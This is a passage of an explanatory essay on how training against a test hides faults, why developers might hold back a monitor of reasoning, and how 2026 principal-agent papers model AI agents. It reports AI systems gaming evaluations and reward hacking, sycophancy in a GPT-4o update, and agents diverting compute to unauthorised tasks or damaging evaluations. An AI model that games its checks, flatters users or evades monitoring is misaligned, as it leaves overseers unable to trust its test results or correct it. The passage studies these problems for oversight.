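In the earlier release example, the test caught 80 of the 100 faulty models in every 1,000, and a model that passed had a 2.4 per cent chance of being faulty. Suppose a company uses a similar test on 1,000 programs and trains the builder until they all pass. Of the 80 programs that the test originally caught, training fixes 60, but the other 20 now pass with their faults still in place. Together with the 20 that the test missed from the start, this means training has cut the number of faulty programs from 100 to 40. But a program that passes now has a 4 per cent chance of being faulty, up from 2.4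 per cent, and the test can't detect any of the 40.

If training had fixed only 20 of those programs and taught the builder to pass with the other 60, 80 faulty programs would remain. The test would give the same perfect result, so the company couldn't tell from it which of the two had happened.

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had a problem of this kind, because OpenAI used users' approval both as a reward in training and as a test before release.

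A company can protect a source of evidence about a model's misbehaviour by not using it in training. OpenAI has said that it doesn't show models' written reasoning to the automated graders that assign rewards in training. Monitors can still read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it is better evidence if the model has never been rewarded for making it look good. The drawback is that the graders can't penalise a bad plan that appears only in the reasoning. The protection may also be incomplete, since rewards for a model's actions could still change its reasoning indirectly.

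Training on checkers can still be worthwhile despite this objection. In the example, doing so removed at least 20 faults and perhaps 60. But the company also needs a check it hasn't trained on, preferably one that makes different mistakes. Developers will want to train on that one too, because they could fix every fault it finds, but overseers will want to hold it back so that they still have something to measure with. Overseers may struggle to win this argument, because the benefit of holding it back is hard to see until the first check fails.

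Developers can also make a check less reliable by submitting repeatedly to it, even if they never use it as a reward. If each faulty version has a 20 per cent chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten faulty versions passes is about 89 per cent. Limiting the number of attempts, or taking that number into account when judging a pass, would reduce this problem.

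### What have principal-agent models of AI shown?

Several papers from 2026 apply principal-agent theory directly to AI systems. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* has the most formal proofs. It assumes that an evaluation covers only some of the qualities a company cares about, and that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what the company wants. It then proves that the agent puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluation leaves out.

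Suppose a company cares equally about speed and honesty but measures only speed, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the company's real wishes. Speed then counts twice as much as honesty in the agent's decisions. If each quality rises with the square root of the effort put into it, the agent devotes 80 per cent of its effort to speed, when the company would want 50. The proof is sound on its assumptions, but the result follows almost directly from assuming that the evaluation affects behaviour and leaves honesty out, which makes some neglect of honesty likely from the start. The size of the effect is more useful to know, and the paper suggests estimating it by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation.

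A second proof concerns agents that use tools. Any pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. If one pair in ten matters, ten tools give about 15 things to check, counting the tools themselves, and 100 tools give about 595. A company that runs one check per tool would cover about 69 per cent of them with ten tools and 17 per cent with 100. The proof assumes that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, which is plausible for human testers but less certain if checker models become very cheap. The paper also conjectures, with only partial analysis, that sufficiently capable agents will move from exploiting an evaluation to damaging it.

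Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue for the general approach in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, but they don't prove or test it. They point out that an agent supervising others can't see everything those agents have read or all of their reasoning, much as a manager can't watch every employee. In their illustration, an employer earns about $1,433 on average by paying a miner a bonus for finding gold, compared with $1,000 by paying a fixed wage, because the bonus makes the miner work hard. A miner wants money, but it is much less clear what a company could offer a trained model.

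Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, found that describing incentives in the instructions had no detectable effect on how often models succeeded, in 240 runs with two real models. A policy that controlled resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. But those resources included stronger models and more computing for each task, so the improvement may show only that extra resources help.

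Su also simulated agents that respond to a contract covering resources, verification and continued employment. The contract cut the rate at which they gamed their measures from 0.333 to 0.115. The simulation assumes how agents respond to incentives, so the result doesn't show whether real models would respond the same way.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy with many companies rather than one. AI agents divert some computing power from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the real problem. Diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits every company. When agents divert more, companies need fewer workers, wages fall and the remaining useful AI work becomes more profitable. The model assumes that agents care somewhat about profits, so this gives them a reason to divert less. The risk of a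 common loss weakens that reason, because it reduces profits but not what the agents gain from the unauthorised task.

Pinter finds that people aren't necessarily better off if every company spends more on checking its agents. Diversion falls at first, but wages then rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement. A small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can do better. This resembles the case for companies slowing down together, although it follows from a theoretical model, not data. Pinter used frontier AI models to estimate realistic values. The central estimates implied fairly little diversion, which is mildly reassuring, but they came from the kind of system whose behaviour is in question.
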